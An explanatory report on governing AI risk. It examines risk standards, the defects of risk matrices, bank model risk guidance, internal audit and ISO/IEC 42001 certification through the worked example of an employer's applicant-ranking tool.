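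ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and societies, and to take the results into account when they assess risks. But each organisation decides how much weight to give those results, which is too much discretion for a standard meant to show that a product is legal.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the public enquiry draft of prEN 18228, uses the Act's concept of risk instead. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and the draft covers harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. Damage to property or the environment counts when it can affect people in one of those ways. The draft states that it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". Several of its definitions come from standards for medical devices, where manufacturers have long had to consider risks to patients separately from risks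 to their own business.

A provider that follows the draft first sets criteria for acceptable risk. It then describes the tool's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, looks for hazards, and works out how each could lead to harm. In the hiring case, the hazard might be training data with few successful applicants who had taken a career break. The tool might then rank a parent returning from leave 300th, and she would miss an interview she deserved.

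After estimating and evaluating the risks, the provider tests the system, introduces controls and judges whether the remaining risks are acceptable, individually and overall. Once the system is on the market, the provider keeps collecting information and acts on it.

The draft's requirements on misuse come closest to addressing the employer's conduct. For example, busy recruiters might read only the first page of a list that the instructions require them to review in full. The provider can foresee this, so it must address the risk in advance, perhaps by changing how the tool displays the list. Like EN 18286, however, the draft doesn't bind the employer. It also requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it doesn't specify an acceptable level.

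### Scores and their defects

Many organisations don't calculate expected losses. They use a risk matrix, a grid that combines a rating for likelihood with a rating for severity. Under the UK government's toolkit, a team gives each risk a likelihood score and an impact score from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. These are some of its bands:

| Score | Likelihood | Financial loss to the organisation | Cost to citizens |
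|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | Under £10,000 | Under £1,000 |
| 2 | 5% to 20% | £10,000 to £50,000 | £1,000 to £5,000 |
| 3 | 20% to 50% | £50,000 to £200,000 | £5,000 to £20,000 |
| 4 | 50% to 80% | £200,000 to £1 million | £20,000 to £100,000 |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over £1 million | Over £100,000 |

If the employer is a government department and the invented amounts are in pounds, the possible claim has a 2% likelihood and would cost £500,000, so it scores 1 × 4 = 4. The harm to applicants is almost certain and comes to £1 million, so it scores 5 × 5 = 25, the maximum. The toolkit sensibly sets its limits for citizens at a tenth of those for the organisation, so a loss to citizens scores as highly as an organisational loss ten times its size. But this helps only if the team thinks to fill in the column for citizens.

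The team also has to decide whether "cost to citizens" means the total or the cost per person. Each applicant loses £5,000, which is on the border between scores 2 and 3, so the harm scores 10 or 15 if the team uses the cost per person. One careful team could therefore give the harm a score of 10 and another a score of 25.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Even a well-designed matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, and sometimes a higher rating to the smaller one.

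For example, a 19% chance of losing £190,000 has an expected loss of £36,100 and scores 2 × 3 = 6 under the UK bands. A 21% chance of losing £51,000 has an expected loss of £10,710 but scores 3 × 3 = 9. The smaller risk gets the higher score because its likelihood is just over a band boundary.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats Cox's example of a risk matrix from a US military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The first loses 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second, but the matrix rates the first as a medium risk and the second as a high risk.

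Cox's proof starts from the modest requirement that every hazard in the top category be riskier than every hazard in the bottom one. Suppose probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, risk is their product, and the cell where both are lowest is in the bottom category. Every cell in the row for the lowest probabilities includes hazards with a probability close to zero, so their risk is close to zero however severe they are. Some hazards in the bottom category are riskier than that, so no cell in this row can belong to the top category. The same argument rules out every cell in the column for the lowest severities.

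Cox also requires that a small increase in probability and severity not take a hazard straight from the bottom category to the top, and that cells covering similar risks share a category as far as possible. In a matrix that meets all three conditions, every cell in the lowest row and the lowest column has to be in the bottom category, so any disaster in the "rare" row is rated a minor risk.

The scores in the UK toolkit have a similar weakness. A 4% chance of losing £100 million scores 1 × 5 = 5, while an 85% chance of losing £60,000 scores 5 × 3 = 15. The expected loss from the first is about 80 times larger.

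A risk matrix can do worse than chance. Suppose a matrix splits both probability and severity at 0.5, and the two add up to 0.75 for every hazard. A hazard with 0.375 on both scales rates low, although its risk is 0.14. A hazard with a probability of 0.15 and a severity of 0.6 rates medium, although its risk is only 0.09. Every "medium" hazard in this group is less risky than every "low" one. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, notes that severity often rises as probability falls, because many situations combine frequent small problems with rare serious ones.

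Multiplying the scores causes a separate problem because they are ranks, like first and second place in a race, and the distance between ranks can vary. Krisper points out that people multiply these numbers even though nobody would multiply the words they stand for, such as "high" and "moderate".

The ranking can also depend on the direction of the scale, according to a summary of a later study published by SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers. If 5 is the worst rating, a risk rated 2 and 5 scores 2 × 5 = 10 and one rated 3 and 4 scores 3 × 4 = 12, so the second ranks as worse. If the scale is reversed so that 1 is the worst rating, the same risks score 4 × 1 = 4 and 3 × 2 = 6. A lower score is now worse, so the first risk ranks as worse.

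Cox recommends using matrices cautiously and explaining the judgements behind them, while Krisper would abandon them. He would instead have the employer estimate plausible ranges, such as an error rate between 0.5% and 3% and a loss per person between $1,000 and $15,000. A computer would draw thousands of combinations from those ranges and calculate how often the yearly harm exceeds a given amount. The harm could be anywhere from $100,000 to $9 million, and a single score would not show this range.

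People defend risk matrices as a simple tool for when data is scarce, and a matrix may well be good enough to start a conversation. But an employer that receives 20,000 applications a year can collect data, so Krisper has the better case here. He concedes that his method can also miss a risk that nobody thought of.

### Who sets the limit

Even with better estimates, the employer must still decide how much harm to accept. If it accepts an error rate of up to 2%, the tool passes at 1%. If it accepts only 0.5%, it has to halve the errors or stop using the tool. The tool would still pass the first limit and fail the second if its true rate were 0.9% or 1.1%. An applicant should therefore care more about where the employer sets the limit than about how precisely it estimates the risk.

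The UK government calls this limit "risk appetite" and considers defining it the hardest part of any risk toolkit. It offers five levels, from "averse" to "eager", which departments should adapt. At the averse level for fairness, a department accepts no project that may discriminate unfairly or affect people's rights. At the eager level, it accepts a high risk of unfair discrimination if "exceptional benefits could be realised" and it takes appropriate steps to reduce the risk. Two departments could therefore disagree on whether the same ranking tool, with its score of 25, is acceptable.

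Senior leaders set the risk appetite, and the toolkit recommends that the departmental board approve it. The applicants, who bear most of the harm, have no vote on it. NIST's framework doesn't prescribe a level of risk tolerance.

The toolkit sensibly treats a lack of contestability as a risk, but the cautious levels in its example table of risk appetites accept only projects that people are unlikely to contest. An employer could meet that limit by making better decisions, or by never telling applicants that software ranked them. Counting complaints as a risk can therefore make accountability look like something to minimise.

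### Banks and their models

American banks have the longest experience with a framework of this kind under a public supervisor. Their models for ranking borrowers have much in common with tools that rank applicants. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on "model risk", the risk of relying on a model that is wrong or that staff misuse. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank supervisor, adopted the guidance in 2017. It was not law, but banks had a strong reason to follow it because bank examiners used it.

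The three agencies replaced the guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main ideas of the earlier guidance. Banks commonly keep an inventory of their models, test them during development and validate them, normally before first use. Validation includes checking whether the design makes sense and comparing the model's outputs with actual outcomes, and it continues through monitoring. The guidance calls for "effective challenge" by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get changes made.

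The comparison with real outcomes is difficult because a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and the employer sees how people perform only if it hires them. The employer's ordinary records therefore don't include the wrong rejections that cost applicants $1 million. To find them, the employer would have to interview a random sample of the people whom the tool ranked low.

Under the guidance, a bank that deploys a vendor's model should understand it and monitor whether it remains accurate and fit for the bank's purpose, even though the vendor may keep its code and data secret. By that standard, the employer couldn't excuse a biased ranking by saying that it bought the tool from someone else.

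The 2026 version, however, has much less force. It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies won't criticise a bank merely for not complying, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin also states. Supervisors can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or unsafe or unsound practices. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy.

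The new guidance is also about risk to the bank. The 2011 text defined model risk by "adverse consequences", and the new one narrows this to "adverse financial consequences". Under the new definition, a model that wrongly refuses loans to creditworthy people creates model risk only if the bank loses money as a result. Separate laws protect borrowers from discrimination, but the OCC also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring whose appendix dealt with compliance issues.

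Later in 2026 the OCC (2026) published a separate framework for bank examiners that covers generative AI and agents. It has sixteen components, including human oversight, testing and independent challenge. The OCC asks examiners to focus more on the potential consequences of a failure than on technical sophistication, so a simple program that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC doesn't require banks to define a separate risk appetite for AI. The framework relies heavily on "illustrative" considerations and examiners' judgement, so its effect will depend on what examiners do when they find a problem.

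### Evidence from use

Many companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, find AI standards and frameworks complex and hard to navigate, according to *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department heard this in discussions with industry and developed a simpler tool in response. The finding does not address whether using the frameworks reduces harm.

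In 2008, Cox found little rigorous research on whether risk matrices improve decisions, although standards had already spread their use to fields as different as terrorism and road building. His own mathematical results prove that matrices can mislead, but they don't measure how often matrices lead managers to make worse decisions.

Research on the effects of adopting a framework has to account for how differently organisations can adopt the same one. The UK toolkit recommends testing by people independent of the project team and logging that makes a system auditable. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) points out that the toolkit doesn't specify how independent the testers must be or how much a log proves. One department could hire an outside laboratory and another could ask colleagues from a neighbouring team, and both could truthfully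 report that they follow the toolkit.

None of this evidence measures harm to the people affected, and neither would a survey of how many companies have adopted a framework or written an AI policy. The employer could measure this harm on a small scale by interviewing a random sample of low-ranked applicants before it adopts a framework and another sample afterwards, and counting how many in each it should have shortlisted.

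## Internal audit of AI

If the employer measures how many good applicants its ranking tool rejects, the recruiters who chose the tool will probably do the measuring, and they may not welcome a bad result. Many organisations therefore have an internal audit function, a team that checks how well the organisation manages its risks and reports its findings to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit as standard in listed companies, financial services and the public sector.

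Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI researchers often use "internal audit" more loosely, to mean any audit by an organisation's own people. Engineers who test their company's model before release are doing an internal audit in this sense, even if the board never hears the result.

### The three lines model

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, divides risk management into three "lines". The first line is the operating teams, which at the employer are the recruiters and their head. They use the ranking tool, are responsible for its risks and have to fix what goes wrong. The second line is risk and compliance staff, who help the recruiters but also monitor and challenge them, for example by choosing the fairness test and reviewing the results each month. The third line is internal auditors, who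 take no part in running the tool. They check the work of both groups and report to the board, usually through its audit committee.

The board needs its own source of information because many directors work part-time and depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Suppose the chief risk officer reports that the hiring tool wrongly rejects 0.2% of applicants. The head of internal audit tells the board whether to believe that figure. She might say it is far too low because the recruiters counted only the mistakes that applicants complained about.

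The model has critics, and it works badly when roles are unclear. For example, the employer's auditors might assume that compliance staff test the tool for age bias, while compliance staff assume the auditors do. The IIA's standards require the head of internal audit to coordinate with everyone else who provides assurance, partly to find such gaps.

### What makes an internal auditor independent

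An internal auditor's independence depends mostly on who can reward, obstruct or dismiss her. If an employer uses an AI recruitment tool, the audit committee should receive her reports, approve her audit plan and decide her pay, and the head of recruitment should have no say in any of this. She needs to see records without asking the recruiters' permission. She also can't have helped to choose or configure the tool, or she would be auditing her own work.

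Neither a professional certificate nor a separate office makes an internal auditor independent. Hiring an outside firm to do the internal audit is only a limited help, because ISO/IEC would still count the firm as a first party. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed arrangement, in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists and decides how much sensitive information each one sees.

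Even the right reporting line can fail to keep internal auditors independent. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them. For instance, an auditor who hopes to run a department at the same company in two years has a reason to be lenient with its managers.

### Auditing the ranking tool

In the method that Gomez and colleagues describe, internal auditors first learn how the organisation works, assess its risks, list everything they could audit, and propose a plan for the board to approve. They then carry out the audits and report their findings. An AI system that is left off the list, such as a ranking tool, won't be audited, however risky it is.

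The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published a framework for auditing AI in 2017 and 2018. Schuett judged its passages on internal audit rather short and somewhat outdated, and the institute revised it in 2024. The Chartered IIA's *Internal Audit Code of Practice* gives general guidance on running an internal audit function. Boards of companies, financial services firms and charities in Britain and Ireland can compare their own functions with it.

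*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) proposes a widely cited procedure for auditing a single AI system. Its five stages are scoping, mapping, collecting artefacts, testing and reflection. The procedure is meant for companies that audit their own systems before release, which is internal audit in the looser sense, but a deployer's auditor can follow the same order.

During scoping, the employer's auditor establishes what the tool is for, who it could harm and what counts as failure. Suppose the board has set a limit of 100 wrong rejections a year. During mapping, she finds out who handles the tool and where it could go wrong, mainly by talking to people. She might learn that one regional office automatically rejects low-ranked applicants, although company policy requires a recruiter to review every application.

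She then collects the artefacts, meaning the documents and records that show how people chose, set up and used the tool:

| Evidence | What the auditor looks for | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI inventory | The tool, its version and every office that uses it | One office uses it but isn't on the list |
| Owner | A named manager who can switch the tool off | "The vendor handles that" |
| Vendor contract | Rights to test results, logs and notice of updates | The vendor may change the model without notice |
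| Logs | Each applicant's rank and who opened the application | Records exist only for people the employer hired |
| Override rate | How often recruiters depart from the ranking | Almost never |
| Complaints | How many applicants objected, and what happened next | None, because no applicant knows about the tool |

A low override rate can mean that the tool works very well or that recruiters barely check its rankings. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tool ranks 16,000 of 20,000 applicants too low for an interview and recruiters override it for 32 of them, or 0.2%. To find out why the rate is so low, the auditor draws 400 of the rejected applications at random and asks experienced recruiters to read them without seeing the rankings. They would have shortlisted five. Five in 400 implies about 200 wrong rejections a year, compared with at most 32 that the recruiters caught.

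Five cases give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of sampling error, runs from about 65 to 460 people a year, so the auditor can't be sure that the tool exceeds the limit of 100. If she drew 1,600 applications and found 20 mistakes, the interval would narrow to about 120 to 310, entirely above the limit. Reading those applications would take 133 hours at five minutes each. Even 20 mistakes are probably too few to show whether the tool treats older applicants worse, but she could test that separately by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in age.

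In the reflection stage, the auditor compares the results with the limit and agrees repairs with the head of recruitment, setting a deadline and naming a person responsible for each. After the deadline, she checks whether that person has made the repair. If the head of recruitment refuses, the auditor can take the matter to the audit committee.

### When the vendor has the evidence

The auditor can count overrides herself, but she needs the provider to tell her what data it used to train the model. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what vendors disclose when public bodies ask. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, gives vendors a "FactSheet" with 23 open-ended questions about a system's design, data, testing and intended use. More than 300 public bodies use it.

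Two of the researchers scored 39 completed FactSheets on a scale from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure), using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

Vendors did best at explaining what their tools were for, where 16 of the 39 got the top score. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One vendor described its data only as "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one FactSheets gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number. Some vendors reported a figure, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing, but none had tested on a public dataset, so buyers couldn't easily compare products.

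In the interviews, vendors worried that public records laws would let competitors see their answers. Some had built their product on another company's model and didn't know what had gone into it. Many also saw the FactSheet as an advertisement, since the coalition keeps a searchable public registry of FactSheets. Buyers didn't always want technical detail. A finance specialist at one city cared only about how the AI would solve the problem.

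The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, not how well their products work. The sample is small, and the researchers volunteered with the coalition they were studying. The sample also leaves out vendors that never filled in the form, so disclosure across the whole market may well be worse.

A private employer, unlike a city, can promise the vendor confidentiality, but that doesn't help if the vendor itself lacks the information. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation and combining it with pilots, testing and independent audits. If the employer has kept rejected applications and their rankings, it can also run the test on them without the vendor's help.

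### What New York's comptroller found

Companies rarely publish internal audit reports, so the better evidence on how organisations check their own AI comes from government. New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audits both state agencies and New York City. (He has also audited how the city enforces its law on hiring tools.)

In April 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reported on four state agencies, which deal with ageing, prisons, motor vehicles and transport. According to *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* (Werner, 2025), a post on the blog of a company that sells AI audits, none of the agencies regularly audited its AI systems for accuracy, bias or reliability, and none had trained staff in risks such as algorithmic bias. Only the Department of Motor Vehicles had its own AI policy, and the department had exempted its facial recognition system from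 review. The Office for the Aging wasn't sure whether the state's AI policy covered its AI companion device for older people.

Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025) adds that the state had no inventory of the AI it used, and that its policy had only two sentences on managing bias. The comptroller made seven recommendations. According to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025), the state's technology office and several agencies said they would consider or adopt them, and the Department of Motor Vehicles disputed some findings but agreed to make changes.

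New York City has had longer to respond to DiNapoli's three recommendations on its AI governance, made in 2023, but his follow-up of 27 August 2026 found all three only "partially implemented", according to Smart Cities Dive. The city still had not finished its requirements for approving AI tools or its procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that it also had no complete inventory and no formal process for the public to raise concerns. The city relied on agencies to report their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary.

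The city replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools, but that list could still be incomplete. City law also required a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, with a process for public complaints, by June 2026. When the follow-up appeared, City Hall had budgeted six positions for the office but had announced little else about it.

The comptroller examined controls at only four agencies and did not assess harm to the public. But he found gaps in basic work that operating and risk staff should have done. An internal auditor at one of these agencies would have had no complete list of systems to choose from and few criteria to test them against.

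### The case for internal audit at frontier developers

Schuett argues that frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, need internal audit too. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly in these models, and the methods for assessing them are new, so some of a developer's risk assessments will be wrong. The people who test a model during development often also built it and want to release it. Internal auditors could question the choice of tests and challenge overly favorable interpretations of the results.

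Internal auditors could also check whether a developer keeps its promises. Several developers have said they will pause development if their safeguards are inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude the safeguards are adequate.

Schuett concedes that internal audit would add bureaucracy and could delay a release by weeks or months, and that few people know both AI and auditing. He considers the delays worthwhile, partly because rushed releases can hurt developers. When he wrote, none of the frontier developers seemed to have an internal audit function. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) has since included one among its criteria for rating developers.

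Gomez and colleagues compare what an internal audit function could examine. Audits of the model itself give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they are expensive and go out of date fastest, in an industry with a major release roughly every 110 days. Audits of governance, which cover matters such as who can approve or block a release, are cheaper and stay valid for longer. However, they could miss a dangerous model that passed every required approval step, which is a good reason to do both kinds of audit.

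### Commitment 8

The EU has since brought internal audit into its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can sign as a way of complying with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter (text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page) applies to models with "systemic risk", and its drafters assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 providers. Under Commitment 8, signatories assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board assurance about it.

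This is close to the three lines model. A large provider is presumed to comply if it meets four conditions. A board committee or another independent body oversees the risks. Executives in charge of research or products manage them. A different executive without those duties monitors the work. Someone such as a head of internal audit gives the board assurance, with support from an internal audit function "or equivalent" and from outsiders where appropriate. Signatories also commit to giving these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

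The wording leaves some room, since a company could call many things "equivalent" to internal audit. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to interpret the commitment, based on its wording, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rules. It concentrates on the division of responsibilities because "the need for clarification is greatest here". It also compares the rules with best practice in other safety-critical industries and gives providers a detailed checklist. The report was published on 28 October, almost three months after the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models.

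Schuett found no rules on internal audit in the AI Act. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) states that the Act requires developers and providers to establish internal audit, but Schuett's reading is better, because the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, which is different from internal audit. The employer has no duty under Commitment 8 either, because it deploys a ranking tool and doesn't provide a general-purpose model.

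### Findings that management can ignore

The main objection to internal audit is that its findings stay inside the company. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders don't see internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies carry them out in different ways and rarely share the results. Managers can also accept every recommendation and agree to a deadline, then let the deadline pass without making the changes.

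Defenders of internal audit reply that the auditor reports to the board, which can overrule or replace managers. This is a good answer when managers are hiding a problem that the board would want to fix. It is weaker when the board counts only the company's own losses, because an accurate report may then confirm that fixing the problem would cost the company more than it would save.

Boards can also lose a dispute with management. Schuett recalls that OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information. Some of those directors had to resign after criticism from inside and outside the company. Schuett says it is hard to know whether internal audit would have changed anything. Better information might have strengthened the directors' case, but it wouldn't have given them the staff's support.

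Regulators' access to internal records is a stronger safeguard, because a regulator doesn't share the company's interests. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena objects that providers don't have to disclose the judgements behind their safety claims, such as when to stop testing. That is only partly true for signatories of the code, who commit to recording "key decisions" in their risk assessments and showing them to the AI Office on request. The code's list of records doesn't name internal audit reports, though the Office could presumably ask for them.

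Auditors could become more guarded if they expect outsiders to read their reports. The vendors in Kuehnert and colleagues' study held back information because they expected competitors to see it. Sharing reports confidentially with a regulator should cause less of this than publishing them, although a company may fear its regulator more than its competitors. Publication also doesn't guarantee action. New York City's recommendations were public for three years, and the city still hadn't fully carried out any of them.

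If management and the board both ignore a finding, someone inside the company can still tell the authorities. Schuett suggests that internal audit could also receive reports from worried employees, because it is independent of management and can go straight to the board. The code gives several example indicators of a healthy risk culture, and one is that the company doesn't retaliate against people who publish information about systemic risks, or give it to the authorities, when they reasonably believe it to be true. This is not a separate commitment. The drafters noted that existing legal protection for whistleblowers is limited and urged the AI Office to set up its own channel for anonymous reports.

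The code's indicator doesn't cover the employer's auditor. If she told a regulator about the 200 applicants, her protection would depend on the whistleblowing and employment law of the country where she works.

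## Certifying an organisation's AI management system

Companies rarely share internal audit reports with outsiders, so the reports do little to convince customers or the public. A company can instead pay an outside certifier to examine how it manages AI, usually against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023.

### What the standard requires

ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's "AI management system", meaning its policies and objectives for developing, providing or using AI, and the processes it uses to meet them. The organisation has to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, and assess both the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people. It then selects controls to deal with those risks. Its internal auditors check whether the management system works in practice, and senior managers review the results.

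Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls. For each one, the organisation records whether it applies and justifies any exclusion. *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026), by the consultancy Tesseract Academy, explains that this record, called the statement of applicability, determines what the certificate covers. The crosswalk in the title is a NIST table that matches NIST's own AI framework to ISO/IEC 42001. None of the table's 281 references leads to Annex A, although a user can usually work out the right control from the numbering.

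ISO/IEC 42001 sets no performance level for any AI system and, according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page, "does not mandate specific AI controls". One employer might aim to wrongly reject at most 100 applicants a year, and another at most 1,000. Both could receive a certificate if they managed their AI as the standard requires and met their own objectives. The certifier must confirm that an employer's risk assessment reflects what it actually does with AI, so an employer that ignored the risk to applicants should fail. But the standard gives no figure that the certifier could use to reject the limit of 1,000.

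### From application to certificate

Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers management systems of every kind, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces clauses from both in a checklist for certifiers, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

The employer first proposes a scope, which might be the whole company or a single service. The certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The certifier also asks whether the employer will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors need that material for an adequate audit, the audit can't go ahead until they get access.

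In stage 1, the auditors review the documents and judge whether the employer is ready. LRQA, one certifier, usually spends two days on this visit, which includes a discussion with top management, according to its *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*. In stage 2, the auditors check whether the employer follows its own policies and procedures. They interview staff, watch them work and examine a sample of records.

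Sampling can easily miss a problem. Suppose company policy requires a recruiter to review every application, but recruiters skip 2% of them. If an auditor checks 30 applications at random, the chance that she finds no breach is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. With 150 applications, it falls to about 5%. ISO/IEC 17021-1 doesn't fix a sample size, but it requires auditors to warn the client that sampling introduces uncertainty.

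The auditors record each breach of a requirement as a "nonconformity", either minor or major. A missing training record would probably be minor. Failing to assess how the ranking tool affects applicants would probably be major, because it casts doubt on the whole management system. The employer has to analyse the cause and propose a remedy. The auditors may not suggest one, since they would then be checking their own advice at the next visit. Before granting the certificate, the certifier has to verify that the employer has corrected every major nonconformity, but it only needs to accept a plan for correcting the minor ones. If it can't verify the major corrections within six months, it has to repeat stage 2.

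Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. It normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit in each of the first two and a full renewal audit in the third. Surveillance audits cover the organisation's internal audits, complaints, changes to the system and earlier nonconformities. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, reported that its first surveillance audit under ISO/IEC 42001, in November 2025, ended with no findings. This means only that the auditors found no nonconformities in what they examined.

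The certifier has to suspend the certificate if the employer seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or refuses a surveillance audit. If the employer doesn't fix the problem in time, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

### How long the auditors stay

The length of the audit depends mainly on how many people work with AI. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, from an audit firm, gives a table of auditor days that it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006. These are some of its rows:

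| People working with AI | User of AI | Producer of AI | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 3.5 days | 5 days | 6.5 days |
| 16–25 | 4.5 days | 7 days | 9.5 days |
| 46–65 | 7 days | 10 days | 13 days |
| 126–175 | 9 days | 13 days | 17.5 days |

Part-time work counts in proportion. If 40 recruiters each spend a quarter of their time with the ranking tool, they count as ten people. Another eight full-time staff might maintain the tool and oversee its risks, which brings the total to 18. As a user of AI, the employer would start from 4.5 auditor days, or from 9.5 if it had also built the tool.

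At eight hours a day, 4.5 days is 36 hours, including the time needed to write the report. Rereading 400 rejected applications, as the employer's internal auditor did, would take 33 of those hours, and even that sample gave only a rough estimate of wrong rejections. The certifier's auditors therefore don't have time to measure the tool's error rate themselves, but they can check whether and how the employer has measured it.

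The table doesn't include the number of applicants. An employer that automated more of its hiring would need fewer recruiters, so its base audit time would be shorter even though the software was making more of the decisions. Certifiers can partly correct for this. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, looks at the complexity of the AI system and the sensitivity of its use, and adjusts the base time for the characteristics of the organisation and its AI.

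### Who checks the certifier

Anyone can issue a certificate, so buyers need a reason to trust the certifier. Accreditation bodies such as UKAS in Britain, ANAB in the United States and RvA in the Netherlands assess whether certifiers are competent and impartial. They belong to a worldwide network of 99 accreditation bodies, according to the website of the International Accreditation Forum (IAF).

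ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum qualifications for AI auditors. According to the sample text of the standard from ISO (2025), each auditor must have worked full-time for at least four years in IT or data protection, and for at least a year with AI. Each also needs at least 24 hours of training and some supervised experience of auditing management systems. The team as a whole must be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed.

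One year of experience with AI isn't much for judging whether an employer has chosen a sensible test for bias. The team can bring in technical experts, who may advise the auditors but not act as auditors. Under a transitional rule, a team leader can also qualify with experience of three information security audits instead of three AI audits. Such a rule was hard to avoid when the standard was so new, but some early audits may have had a leader who knew far more about information security than about AI.

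The independence rules are stricter, although the client still pays the certifier. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, data protection, information security or risk, and it may not carry out their internal audits under another name. It also may not outsource the certification audit.

ISO and IEC published these AI-specific rules, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025, about nineteen months after certifiers could begin selling ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, according to Tesseract Academy. In the meantime, accreditation bodies had to rely on more general requirements. ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to the certifier Schellman in September 2024. Schellman then certified the AI developer Anthropic, which announced the certification in January 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). An early certificate still has some value to a buyer, but nobody had yet assessed its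 issuer against the AI-specific rules.

Checking a certifier's accreditation can also be difficult. The British certifier BSI announced in November 2025 that UKAS had accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001, and BSI (2026) added accreditation from ANAB the following March. Tesseract Academy searched UKAS's public register that August and did not find the standard's number, so a buyer would have had to ask BSI for the accreditation documents.

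### How to read a certificate

Microsoft's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies only to Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, according to the company's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*. Customers can use the certificate in their own assessments, but Microsoft tells them to engage an assessor for their own processes and use of Copilot. If a recruiter asks Copilot to pick the ten best applicants, the certificate is evidence about how Microsoft manages Copilot, but not about how the employer supervises the recruiter.

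The employer would need a certificate for its role as a user of AI. Auditdata (2026), a Danish company, has published one of this kind:

| Item | On Auditdata's certificate | What a reader should check |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity and site | Auditdata A/S, at an address in Copenhagen | Is this the company, and the office, that uses the AI system? |
| Role and scope | Use of AI in software development, consulting and internal processes | Does the system fall within this description? |
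| Exclusions | Reference to version 02 of the statement of applicability | Which of the 38 controls did the company leave out? |
| Dates | Decision on 9 April 2026, surveillance due within a year | Has the latest surveillance audit taken place? |

The certificate refers to the statement of applicability without reproducing it, so a reader who wants to know about exclusions has to ask the company. The reader should also look for an accreditation body's mark and confirm that the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001, because accreditation for information security doesn't include it.

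The scope of a certificate deserves the most attention, because the company chooses it. Schellman observes that organisations generally build their certifications around services for customers, since customers are usually the ones asking for certification. Only some also include their internal use of AI, according to BDO's *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust*. A software company could therefore hold a valid certificate for the product it sells while its human resources department ranks job applicants with a tool that no certifier has examined.

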